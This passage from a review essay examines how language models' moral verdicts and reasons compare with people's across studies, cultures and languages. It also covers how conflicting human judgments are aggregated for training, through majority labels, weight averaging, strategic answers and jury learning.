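Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared models' reasons directly with people's. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, and kept only those that seemed to depend on moral considerations. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item and gave reasons, as did seven language models under the same instructions. In three parts of the dataset, annotators and models chose from fixed lists of reasons, which made their answers easy to compare. When they judged an everyday act wrong, for instance, they could select any of ten principles, including harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect.

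The models matched people's verdicts well but their reasons less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the annotators' majority verdict on 88 to 89 percent of items. Where several principles could be selected as reasons, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both sides chose by the number either side chose. If one person selects harm and respect and another selects harm and honesty, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33. Where only one reason could be selected, the figure is how often two choices matched.

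| Reasons | People with each other | Three leading models with each other | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday acts | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Status of the excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Justice | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The overlap of 0.24 between the models' reasons and people's is close to the 0.27 between annotators. In every row, people's reasons match other people's only somewhat better than they match the models'. Most of the mismatch is therefore ordinary variation in which reasons people mention, which a model could hardly be expected to avoid.

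The models' reasons differed from people's in a consistent direction, which is better evidence of a real difference. In one part of ETHICS, the task is to judge whether an excuse cancels a duty. The annotators' most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (38 percent), while the three leading models most often answered that it was morally wrong (57 percent). In one item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says he doesn't have to because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to paying the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Models also selected promise-keeping much less often than the annotators did, and respect more often.

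Such differences can affect verdicts on other cases. For example, a man who is supposed to return a rental car by six might say that he can't because he crashed it while drunk. Someone who asks whether the excuse cancels the duty might accept it, since the man no longer has a working car to return, but anyone who asks whether he behaved badly would reject it.

Machidon and colleagues also found that Claude's mix of reasons was considerably closer to the annotators' than Gemini's was, even though the two models matched the majority verdict almost equally often.

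The study had few annotators, all from a Central European background, and tried only one way of instructing the models. Its authors also warn that the reasons a model states are not evidence of what caused its verdict. A model may output "morally wrong" as its reason because that phrase often follows a mention of theft, whatever led it to reject the excuse. Dumbfounding raises the same doubt about the annotators, so the study may be comparing stated reasons that did not produce either group's verdicts.

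### Whether a model's choices fit a ranking

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for structure in models' choices rather than in their stated reasons. They argue that if a model decides by weighing moral values, it should be possible to rank the options from most to least wrong. Such a ranking requires transitivity, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C.

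The researchers used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people everywhere share certain basic moral concerns but weight them differently. The principles include physical and emotional care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Each principle had a short description of a violation, which made 21 possible pairs, and five models had to pick the worse violation in each pair. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in total. They read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers "1" and "2", so they did not need to ask each question many times.

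In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices fitted a single ranking. Only eight sets passed when every choice had to have a probability of at least 90 percent. Thirteen sets passed a third test, which allowed a model to switch between several rankings, as a person with mixed feelings might. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

Wasson and colleagues describe this structure as partial and unstable, but 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. There are about 2.1 million (2²¹) ways to answer 21 two-option questions, and only 5,040 of them correspond to a ranking of seven principles, so random answers would pass about once in 400 attempts. A single reversed choice is often enough to fail.

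Failing the test is also not proof that a decision-maker ignores moral considerations. One of the kidney interviewees put years of life first and looked at dependents only when the patients were close on years. Suppose "close" means less than five years apart:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 14 | 1 |
| Z | 18 | 0 |

This rule favors X over Y and Y over Z, because in both pairs the years are close, so dependents settle the choice. But X and Z are eight years apart, so it favors Z over X. No single ranking fits all three choices, although each has an understandable moral reason. Such cycles may be uncommon in practice, since Wasson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people's choices between the same kinds of violation were transitive.

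The effect of presentation order is more damaging. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. In one set of choices from xAI's model Grok, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. A description's position on the page cannot be a moral reason. Order also affects people's moral judgments, and the researchers leave open whether it affects models more.

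Averaging hid this instability. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty or disrespect for authority near the bottom. Most people in the earlier study also ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to cancel a preference for whichever option comes first, so the averages may still reveal a general tendency. But a researcher who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that each model applies its averaged ranking from case to case.

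The researchers also had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because they read each choice from the first word of the answer. Models that reason before answering might be either more or less consistent.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers can measure and alter a language model's internal workings in ways they cannot with a person's. They can change one part of the calculation and see whether the verdict changes, so they do not have to rely on the reasons given in the model's output.

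In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used this approach to test whether models have separate mechanisms for moral judgment. They studied 14 models with published weights and 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, with one phrase better than the other by some standard. Five annotators who did not know the intended standards checked the pairs, and 227 passed.

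| Standard | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before a camping trip | Forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |

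The model had to complete a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child is morally". The researchers measured how much more probable it made words like "good" and "acceptable" than words like "bad" and "wrong". They then tested individual attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier words into the processing of the current one. They reran the model on the worse version (mocking), but replaced one head's output with what it had produced for the better version (comforting). If the answer moves towards "good", that head carries part of the difference between comforting and mocking.

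In each model, the researchers selected ten heads that strongly affected moral answers on an earlier set of phrases. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect whether the standard was moral or not (the ratio between the two shares was 1.00 when the phrase ended in "morally" and 0.90 when it did not). Disabling the ten heads weakened the models' preference for the better version by about a fifth to a quarter. The preference weakened at least as much for pairs about tents and party hosts as for pairs about crying children. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, disabling the heads removed 37 to 39 percent of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts, while disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3 percent.

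The heads matter even when no one's conduct is at issue. When the word "morally" was absent, they mattered as much for winning or losing a raffle as for prudence and etiquette. They seem to be part of a general mechanism for telling good from bad.

Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity that a separate program learns to pick out. The features that had seemed to mark moral content mostly responded to the word "morally". They were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a phrase about real wrongdoing. Earlier studies often called a component moral because it reacted differently to moral and neutral text, but this result shows that such a difference can easily mislead. They mention one exception, a 2026 study by Yu and co-authors that traced moral foundations inside 14 models and contrasted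 them with social norms.

The models distinguished between the standards. For 81 to 92 percent of the prompts, their most probable completion of "is a matter of" was the standard that the annotators had chosen. This information had a small effect on the verdicts. In seven of the eight smallest models, removing or exchanging the internal pattern associated with moral words weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 percent and affected other pairs less or not at all.

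A model that uses the same mechanism for moral and other evaluations may still have moral grounds for its verdicts. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment or use a general capacity for evaluating conduct, as Haidt holds. A person who uses the same faculty to condemn theft and bad manners may still condemn theft because it harms the owner. The experiments show where in a model a verdict forms but not which consideration it depends on. An attention head that passes on "bad" might do so because of harm, dishonesty or a broken promise. The experiments also used models much smaller than the leading ones.

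A general sense of good and bad could cause errors if it carries over from one kind of judgment to another. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested for this with 17 sentences about very good and very bad acts, each written in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (.05), but the correlation was much higher for several models, including Qwen2.5 7B (.46) and Gemma 3 27B (.40). On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 and that of a sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29. The closed commercial models largely avoided this mistake.

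The researchers also added objects of different prices to the sentences, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. With these sentences, even some commercial models gave higher economic ratings when the sentence described a good deed. This result is harder to interpret, because the models had to rate the economic value of the whole sentence, while the researchers compared their answers with the price of the object alone. A model might reasonably rate donating a kidney as valuable regardless of the price of the nurse's watch.

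Cho and colleagues tested whether the confusion also appeared in the models' internal activity. They averaged a model's activity over 48 sentences about good acts and subtracted the average over 48 sentences about bad acts, which gave a direction that represents moral value. They found directions for grammar and price in the same way. In most of the models they examined, sentences that scored high on the moral direction also tended to score high on the other two. Reversing the models' activity along the moral direction corrected the confusion, which is evidence that moral information was distorting the ratings.

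The distortion ran mainly in one direction. In the three models that the researchers examined most closely, moral ratings correlated with people's at .91 to .98 and hardly depended on grammar. Comparing only moral ratings with people's would therefore not have revealed the problem.

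## Whose judgments the data contain

When researchers report that a model's answers match people's, they have compared the model with a particular group of people. Schröder and colleagues used ratings from 374 Americans online, and Machidon and colleagues used annotators with a Central European background. A model that matches either group might still poorly predict the moral judgments of people in Lagos or Jakarta.

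### How a population gets into a model

A language model learns first from text, and the people who write online are not representative of humanity. Reddit, for example, supplied many of the situations in Social Chemistry. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) cites company figures showing that 48 million of Reddit's roughly 102 million daily users were in the United States in late 2024. The writers of ordinary text strongly influence even a model with special moral training like Delphi, since training on a tiny share of the Norm Bank was enough to predict most of its verdicts. Text about a group may also come from outsiders. For example, much of what a model learns about morals in rural Pakistan could come from foreigners writing in English.

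Fine-tuning adds the verdicts of annotators, who in Delphi's case were mainly educated, white Americans, according to Jiang and colleagues. Delphi has some information about other cultures. For example, it labels kissing on the cheek as a greeting "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it also labels eating with the left hand "normal" in India, where people consider this unclean. Many of the American annotators might have given the same answer, in which case Delphi correctly predicted their judgment but not that of people in India.

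Developers of general-purpose models usually add another stage of training, in which people rate the model's answers and the model learns to give highly rated answers more often. These raters can influence the model's moral verdicts without recording any verdicts of their own. If they prefer advice that puts a person's own wishes above her parents', the model will give more such advice. Raters also follow the developer's written instructions, so the model learns company policy along with the raters' own views.

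The language a user writes in can also affect whose judgments a model draws on. A question in Chinese may lead it to rely more on what it learned from Chinese text, and therefore on the judgments of a different population.

### Who played the Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. These people found the website themselves and chose to play. About 586,000 of them also filled in an optional survey about themselves. Only 27 percent of this group were women, and most were in their 20s or 30s and had been to college.

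To check whether this mattered for the American players, the researchers gave more weight to players from underrepresented groups until the sample matched the US population in gender, age, income and education. The preferences kept the same direction and order, except for a very weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. This is reassuring, but the method assumes that a 60-year-old woman who plays the game judges like other women her age. People with no interest in driverless cars might judge differently, and reweighting the players can't show whether they do.

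The number of players also varied by country, from 101 to 448,125 among the 130 countries with at least 100 players. If players in each country made about the same number of decisions, the largest national group would have over 4,000 times the influence of the smallest on a model trained on the pooled data. The model could mispredict the judgments of nearly everyone in the smallest group without visibly affecting its overall accuracy.

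### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues described each of the 130 countries by nine preferences, such as saving the young over the old or humans over pets. A program then grouped countries with similar preferences, which produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Countries include | Preferences compared with the other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and many European countries | In between on age and social status |
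| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some places with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women, the fit and people of high status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

All three clusters had about the same moderate preference for people who cross legally, and the same weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

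The researchers express the gaps between clusters in standard deviations, which are hard to interpret because a gap of one standard deviation is small in practice if countries are nearly alike. The figures for individual countries are more helpful. Worldwide, the probability of being saved was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. Only one side survives in a dilemma between young and old, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and players must have saved the young about 75 percent of the time. In the researchers' plot of individual countries, this difference ranges from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so players saved the young about 70 percent of the time in some countries and 80 percent in others. The difference for women over men ranges from about 0 to 0.3, which means players saved the women about 50 to 65 percent of the time.

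A model could therefore ignore nationality and still score well. If it always predicts that players will save the young, it predicts the majority choice both in a country where 70 percent of players do so and in one where 80 percent do. Its accuracy would not show that it had missed the difference between the two countries.

These differences probably don't come only from who happened to play, because they follow several patterns that random differences in recruitment would be unlikely to produce together. Players in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and players in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Players' choices also differed more from Americans' in countries whose answers to the World Values Survey differed more from those of the United States (a correlation of .49).

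### How well models predict national averages

"Which Humans?", a 2023 paper by Mohammad Atari and co-authors, examined claims that language models respond like humans by comparing a model's answers with survey data from many countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's. The same year, Ramezani and Xu compared estimates from GPT-3 with World Values Survey averages by country and topic, and found correlations of only .35 to .41.

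Later models do much better. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models on the same survey, using 19 topics and 55 countries. Survey respondents had rated acts such as divorce or accepting a bribe from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. For each country and topic, a model had to recall the local norms, reason about whether people there would accept the act, and output a score, and the researchers averaged five such scores. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did best, with a correlation of .90 with the survey ratings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached .89. Both models date from 2024, so these results may understate what current models can do.

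The models did worst on violence. For political violence, the average error was 0.41 among the best models and 0.60 among the weakest, or about 1.8 and 2.7 points on the original ten-point scale. Errors were nearly as large for terrorism and wife beating, but only 0.17 and 0.28 for drinking alcohol.

The models did not necessarily lack information about violence. Their scores for terrorism averaged −0.91, close to the minimum of −1, so an average error of this size must come mostly from scores that were lower than the survey averages. Those averages may be too high, because Mohammadi and colleagues counted missing answers as 0, the middle of the scale. If a fifth of a country's respondents skip the question and the rest answer "never justifiable", the country's score is −0.8 and a model that outputs −1 appears wrong.

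The models' correlations with the survey averaged .82 in Western regions and .61 elsewhere. Part of this gap could be statistical. Answers vary less where people condemn nearly everything on the list, and errors of the same size then reduce the correlation more. Comparing average errors would show whether the predictions themselves are worse.

### What a correlation across countries can hide

A correlation of .90 over 55 countries is compatible with very bad predictions for one of them. Suppose a model predicts 54 countries perfectly but gets the last one backwards, rating each act as far above the average as people there rate it below, and the reverse. If answers vary equally around the same average everywhere, the overall correlation is

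(54 − 1) / 55 ≈ .96.

The country that the model gets backwards supplies only 19 of the 1,045 pairs of country and topic.

A program could also do well by ignoring the country and outputting the worldwide average for each topic. Its correlation with the survey would be the square root of the share of variation that lies between topics. If that share were 81 percent, the program would reach .90, the same as the best model. Calculating the correlation across countries separately for each topic would avoid this problem.

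A model can predict a country's average moral judgment perfectly without capturing how much its people disagree. Mohammadi and colleagues also used a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, scoring "morally acceptable" as 1, "morally unacceptable" as −1 and "not a moral issue" as 0. A country where nobody regards contraception as a moral issue then gets the same average, 0, as a country where half the population approves of it and half condemns it. A model that predicts 0 for both would be perfectly accurate but would miss this sharp difference between them.

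### Asking in another language

Mohammadi and colleagues named the country in their prompts, which were in English. Most users write in their own language and don't say where they live, so a model can adapt to them only if the language of the prompt is enough to elicit the moral views common in their country.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared GPT-4o-mini's survey answers with those of each country's population. They asked the model each question ten times, in the languages that interviewers had used in each country, and averaged the answers. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted each language by how many people had answered in it.

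The model's answers varied between languages but did not preserve the differences between countries. They matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Western and non-Western countries were closer together in the model's answers than in the survey, while distances within each group hardly changed or grew slightly. On cheating on taxes, bribery and similar acts, the model's answers were disapproving in almost every language, so national differences nearly disappeared. On issues such as abortion and divorce, its answers clustered around typical Western values. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

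Mohammadi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, which reached a correlation of .84 when they named the country. Some of this probably reflects differences between topics, as with the other models. Still, the two results suggest that a model may have information about a country's views that it doesn't use when someone only asks a question in that country's language. Someone who wants to predict Indonesian views should therefore ask the model what Indonesians think.

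Language is a poor substitute for nationality. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid or Bogotá, and a model that receives only the question can't distinguish the two. Its answers therefore can't reproduce moral differences between countries that share a language.

Zhijing Jin and co-authors tested language models in a much wider range of languages, more than 100, using trolley problems built from the Moral Machine's dilemmas. They compared the models' answers with people's choices and found that agreement varied considerably from one language to another.

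### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

A model that judges a dilemma differently in Chinese than in English may interpret the story differently or reason about it differently. Li and colleagues separated these possibilities by varying both the language of the dilemma and the language in which the model had to write out its reasoning. They tested nine models in all four combinations of English and Chinese, using 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese dataset. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, until she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

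| Change | Average shift in the share of harsh verdicts, Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the reasoning | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Language of the dilemma | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |

Changing the reasoning language had about twice as much effect on how often the models condemned someone as changing the language of the dilemma. Yet the two changes reversed about equally many individual verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas, and on the Chinese dilemmas the reasoning language usually reversed fewer. The overall rate can differ from the number of reversals because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. If 20 verdicts in 100 change, 14 towards leniency and 6 towards harshness, the share of harsh verdicts falls by 8 points. If the split is 12 to 8, it falls by only 4. So the language of the dilemma matters just as much to a user who wants to know whether the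 verdict she received would have been different.

It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from language itself. The instructions gave the model an identity as well as a language, since they described it as a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese. When Li and colleagues told models to write in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Reasoning in Chinese was also only about a quarter as long as in English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts.

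Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. This did not bring them closer to the Chinese dataset, where 50 percent of the verdicts condemned the narrator. The models condemned the narrator in about 30 percent of cases on average, so most were already too lenient. The 50 percent figure is a rough standard because the researchers derived it from the correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

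A prediction that changes with the language can still be correct, because bilingual people also give somewhat different moral answers in a foreign language. Li and colleagues did not put their dilemmas to the same people in both languages, so their study cannot show whether a model's answers change when a bilingual person's would.

### Why a demographic profile can produce a stereotype

Researchers sometimes try to recover the missing variety by telling a model whom to imitate, such as a 60-year-old nurse from Ohio. Predictions from these profiles correlate only weakly with individuals' judgments (.28 in Dillion and colleagues' test), and they can also misrepresent a whole group.

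Suppose 60 percent of one group approve of an act and 40 percent of another group do. A model that gives the most probable answer for each profile will predict approval every time for the first group and condemnation every time for the second.

| Chance that two answers agree | Real people | Profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the first group | 52% | 100% |
| One from each group | 48% | 0% |

Among real people, someone from the other group is almost as likely to agree with you as someone from your own. The profiles turn a modest difference between groups into total opposition and remove the disagreement within each group. Training text may make this worse, because people tend to mention a group's moral views when those views are distinctive. If Ruth were the nurse from Ohio, the model might give her the forgiving attitude that people associate with nurses, even though she thinks heavy drinkers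 have a weaker claim to a kidney.

Researchers can mistake a model's imitation of people from different cultures for evidence about those cultures. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitate people of ten national backgrounds and judge whether the values in 500 answers to questions about public issues were appropriate. The judgments for any two backgrounds matched on fewer than 90 percent of the answers, and those for the Arabic and German backgrounds matched on fewer than 70 percent. Chen and colleagues take these differences as a sign of cultural diversity, but nobody from either group took part in this test, so the differences could equally reflect what the model associates with Arabs and Germans.

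Asking the model to estimate how a group's answers divide avoids the problem in principle, since the model can then output 60 percent instead of a single verdict. GPT-5 gave fairly good estimates of this kind for Americans. Models that give one verdict per case are likely to do worst where the group is most divided. In 2025, Giuseppe Russo and co-authors reported that models matched people's judgments of real-life dilemmas well when nearly everyone agreed, but that the match got much worse as disagreement grew.

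### Evidence that groups differ little

If most people judge alike, it matters less whose verdicts a model learns from. Awad and colleagues split the 492,921 players who had given enough information by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, men and women both favoured saving women, though women did so more strongly. In an analysis of all six traits together, no trait had an effect as large as 0.1 on any preference.

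Jiang and colleagues defend their use of crowdworkers partly by citing the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who argued in 2021 that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery replied in 2023 that intuitions do differ between groups, so the question is not settled.

The Moral Machine's results may also make groups look more alike than they are, because its players everywhere had internet access and an interest in driverless cars. A very religious player may have more in common with the other players than with her congregation.

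The evidence for similarity is strongest for clear cases, such as saving humans over pets, and much weaker for cases in which considerations conflict. Groups with the same preferences can still reach opposite verdicts if they hold those preferences with different strengths. In the invented kidney example, patient A scored 1.6 and patient B scored 1.4, with a weight of 0.5 on each of B's two dependents. Suppose a second group also favours longer life, dependents and sobriety, but gives each dependent a weight of 0.7. B's score rises to 1.8, so this group would usually choose B. A model trained on one group would mispredict the other's usual choice, even though a survey of general preferences would show no difference between them.

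## Combining judgments that conflict

Anyone who trains a single model on people who disagree has to settle their disagreements, and often does so without noticing. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which several annotators label each item and the researchers keep only the majority label. Keeping all the labels changes little by itself, because a model that outputs one label per item still makes the fewest errors by predicting the most common label, and a model that outputs a number minimizes squared error by predicting the average.

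Majority labels can follow a rule that no annotator accepts. Suppose one annotator condemns only harmful acts, a second only broken promises and a third only lies. A harmful act that involves no lie or broken promise gets the label "acceptable", by two votes to one, while a lie that breaks a promise gets the label "wrong". A model that learns these labels perfectly will label an act "wrong" only if it has at least two of the three faults.

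Majority labels also make a model look better than it is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on detecting toxic comments in which performance fell from 0.95 to 0.73 (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) once researchers properly counted the labels of people outside the majority.

### From 1.3 million voters to one model

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, combined judgments openly. They wanted a driverless car with failed brakes to choose as the Moral Machine's players collectively would, if no technical or legal rule settled the matter. Their method has four steps:

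1. **Collect choices.** They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 players, about 14 each.
2. **Learn a model of each player.** Each choice model has weights on 23 features, such as the number of children on one side or whether the pedestrians are crossing illegally.
3. **Summarise.** They averaged all the players' weights to get one model.
4. **Vote.** In a new dilemma, the summary model supplies rankings of the options, and a voting rule picks the winner.

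The third step is there for speed, since a car can't consult 1.3 million models in a split second.

The fourth step seems to require a choice between voting rules, which can pick different winners from the same votes. Plurality picks the option with the most first places. The Borda count gives points for every place, for example two for first and one for second when there are three options. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule hardly matters here, using a property they call swap-dominance. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. With a third option *c*, this means that

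- *a, b, c* is at least as common as *b, a, c*;
- *a, c, b* is at least as common as *b, c, a*;
- *c, a, b* is at least as common as *c, b, a*.

If *a* swap-dominates *b*, a voting rule cannot elect *b* and reject *a*, provided it treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. If it did, we could take the surplus rankings that have *a* above *b* and exchange the two options in each. This can only help *b* and hurt *a*, so *b* should still win and *a* should still lose. But the votes are now the original votes with the two names exchanged, so *a* should win, which is a contradiction.

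In the summary model, the option with the highest score swap-dominates all the others, so it wins or ties under plurality, the Borda count and most other common rules. The car's program therefore only has to find the option with the highest score.

This guarantee assumes that the votes come from the summary model, in which every voter has the same weights and rankings differ only through random noise. It does not cover a vote among people with different priorities, because step 3 averages out those differences before the vote in step 4.

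To check how much averaging distorts the result, the researchers compared the summary model's choices with a Borda count among the separate player models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods picked the same winner 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. These figures measure how well the summary model matches the player models, not how well it predicts people's choices, and many of the player models were probably poor. In a simulation with only ten features, models trained on 30 answers per voter picked the right winner 84.3 percent of the time, and models trained on 100 answers 92.4 percent. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average, which is plausible for random errors, but averaging doesn't make any one player's model more accurate.

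### Sixty against forty

Suppose sixty people choose between kidney patients only by how many decades of life each patient would gain, and forty choose only by how many dependents each patient has. Each person gives the feature they use a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, so the average weights are 0.6 for decades gained and 0.4 for dependents.

| Patient A compared with patient B | Difference in averaged score | Averaged model | Majority vote |
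|---|---|---|---|
| One more decade, one fewer dependent | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | A | A |
| One more decade, two fewer dependents | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | B | A |

The sixty win every dispute of the first kind, and the forty win every dispute of the second. But nobody in the group would choose A in the first case and B in the second, because the sixty would choose A both times and the forty B both times.

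Averaging has an advantage over a head count because the forty can win when the difference in dependents is large enough. But the result also depends on how consistently people answer, since more consistent choices produce larger weights. If the forty were more consistent and had weights of 2, the average weight on dependents would be 0.8, and they would win the first case too. Averaging raw weights therefore gives more influence to people who answer consistently, whether or not they care more.

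The second case also shows that the summary model can pick a different option from the one the voter models favour together. In Noothigattu and colleagues' choice model, a lead of 1 for A gives each of the sixty an 84 percent chance of choosing it, and a deficit of 2 gives each of the forty a 2 percent chance. Together the voter models favour A by 51 to 49, but the summary model picks B. Such mismatches were rare in the Moral Machine data, perhaps because most players lean the same way on the main questions.

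### Minorities and strategic answers

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, calculated how often a minority wins under averaging. They assumed two groups whose members all share the same weights, scaled both sets of weights to the same overall size, and let the options differ in every direction equally often. If we draw each set of weights as an arrow, the minority's share of the disputed cases is

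(angle between the averaged weights and the majority's) / (angle between the minority's weights and the majority's).

In the example, the two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, and the averaged arrow is 33.7 degrees from the majority's. The forty therefore win about 37 percent of disputes, slightly less than their share of the population. The shortfall grows as the angle between the arrows widens. At 150 degrees the forty would win about 26 percent, and if the two groups' weights were exactly opposed they would win none.

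A small shortfall isn't obviously unfair, since the forty would win no disputes under majority voting. Under averaging, they win the ones where the difference in the patients' dependents is largest relative to the difference in years. Strategic answers are a more serious problem.

Suppose each group can report any weights of the same overall size. The sixty could claim a weight of 0.745 on decades and −0.667 on dependents, as if having children counted against a patient. If the forty report honestly, the average weight on dependents is 0.6 × (−0.667) + 0.4 × 1 = 0. The averaged model then ignores dependents, the sixty win every dispute, and no other report would help the forty. Feffer and colleagues prove more generally that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two reports are such that neither group could do better by changing only its own. If the groups are almost opposed and close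 in size, no such pair of reports exists, so at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

Moral Machine players are unlikely to have answered strategically. They chose between crashes instead of reporting weights, and they would have needed to know the size of each group and the direction of the average. The incentive would be stronger if the answers were going to govern real cars or kidney allocation. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends Noothigattu and colleagues' method to other notions of dominance, also calls for protection against lying and against voting more than once. Strategic answers would also mislead anyone studying beliefs. The sixty don't believe that dependents count against a patient, so a model fitted to their reports would match their verdicts without tracking their beliefs.

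Feffer and colleagues discuss two other ways to combine weights. One is to take the median weight on each feature, so that no individual can gain by lying. In the example the medians are 1 and 0, and the forty never win. The other is to use the weights of one person picked at random. The forty then win 40 percent of disputes on average and nobody has a reason to lie, but the outcome depends on luck and on one person's weights alone. Freedman's kidney algorithm, which draws new weights at random as pairs join the exchange, has a similar drawback. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula would be enough, and recommend that people who disagree also have a chance to discuss the issue.

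### Predicting the split

Researchers can also predict how verdicts divide instead of combining them. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a language model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. They suspected that training models to follow instructions and please human raters makes them less pluralistic in this sense, so they compared models before and after that training on international survey questions. They measured the difference between the models' answers and people's answers with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the distance after training rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Americans' answers and from 0.40 to 0.55 for Japanese answers.

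These models are old, and the test used their own answers. Dillion and colleagues found that a model can estimate people's disagreement much better than its own answers reproduce it. Elaborate methods may not be necessary either. *VITAL* (2025) reports that, on health questions, language models represented population distributions better without complex techniques designed for the purpose.

Predicting how people would split over who should get a kidney doesn't decide who gets it. As Gordon and colleagues point out, a predicted split shows how many people disagree but not who they are. If 40 percent of annotators find a comment abusive, it matters whether they are a random 40 percent or the people the comment attacks. Researchers must also choose which population to model, and a model that reproduces that population's views in proportion will reproduce the harmful ones too.

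### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning to show who disagrees. Their model predicts each annotator's label for a new comment from the text and what it has learned about that annotator and the groups she belongs to. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280.

Whoever runs the system chooses the jury's makeup, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries with that makeup, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of these averages. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

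Eighteen moderators of online communities then chose juries. Non-white jurors had 2.9 times the share of seats that they had in the dataset's implicit juries, and the chosen juries changed 14 percent of the classifications. The choice of jury can therefore change how content is classified, but these results don't show which jury is right. Someone still has to choose, although the choice is now visible and others can object to it.

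The jurors' votes are also only predictions. Most annotators rated just 20 comments, so the predictions must rely partly on other people's answers, as in Kim and colleagues' Moral Machine model. An annotator's unusual views may therefore not be represented even when that annotator is on the jury.

### One model per person

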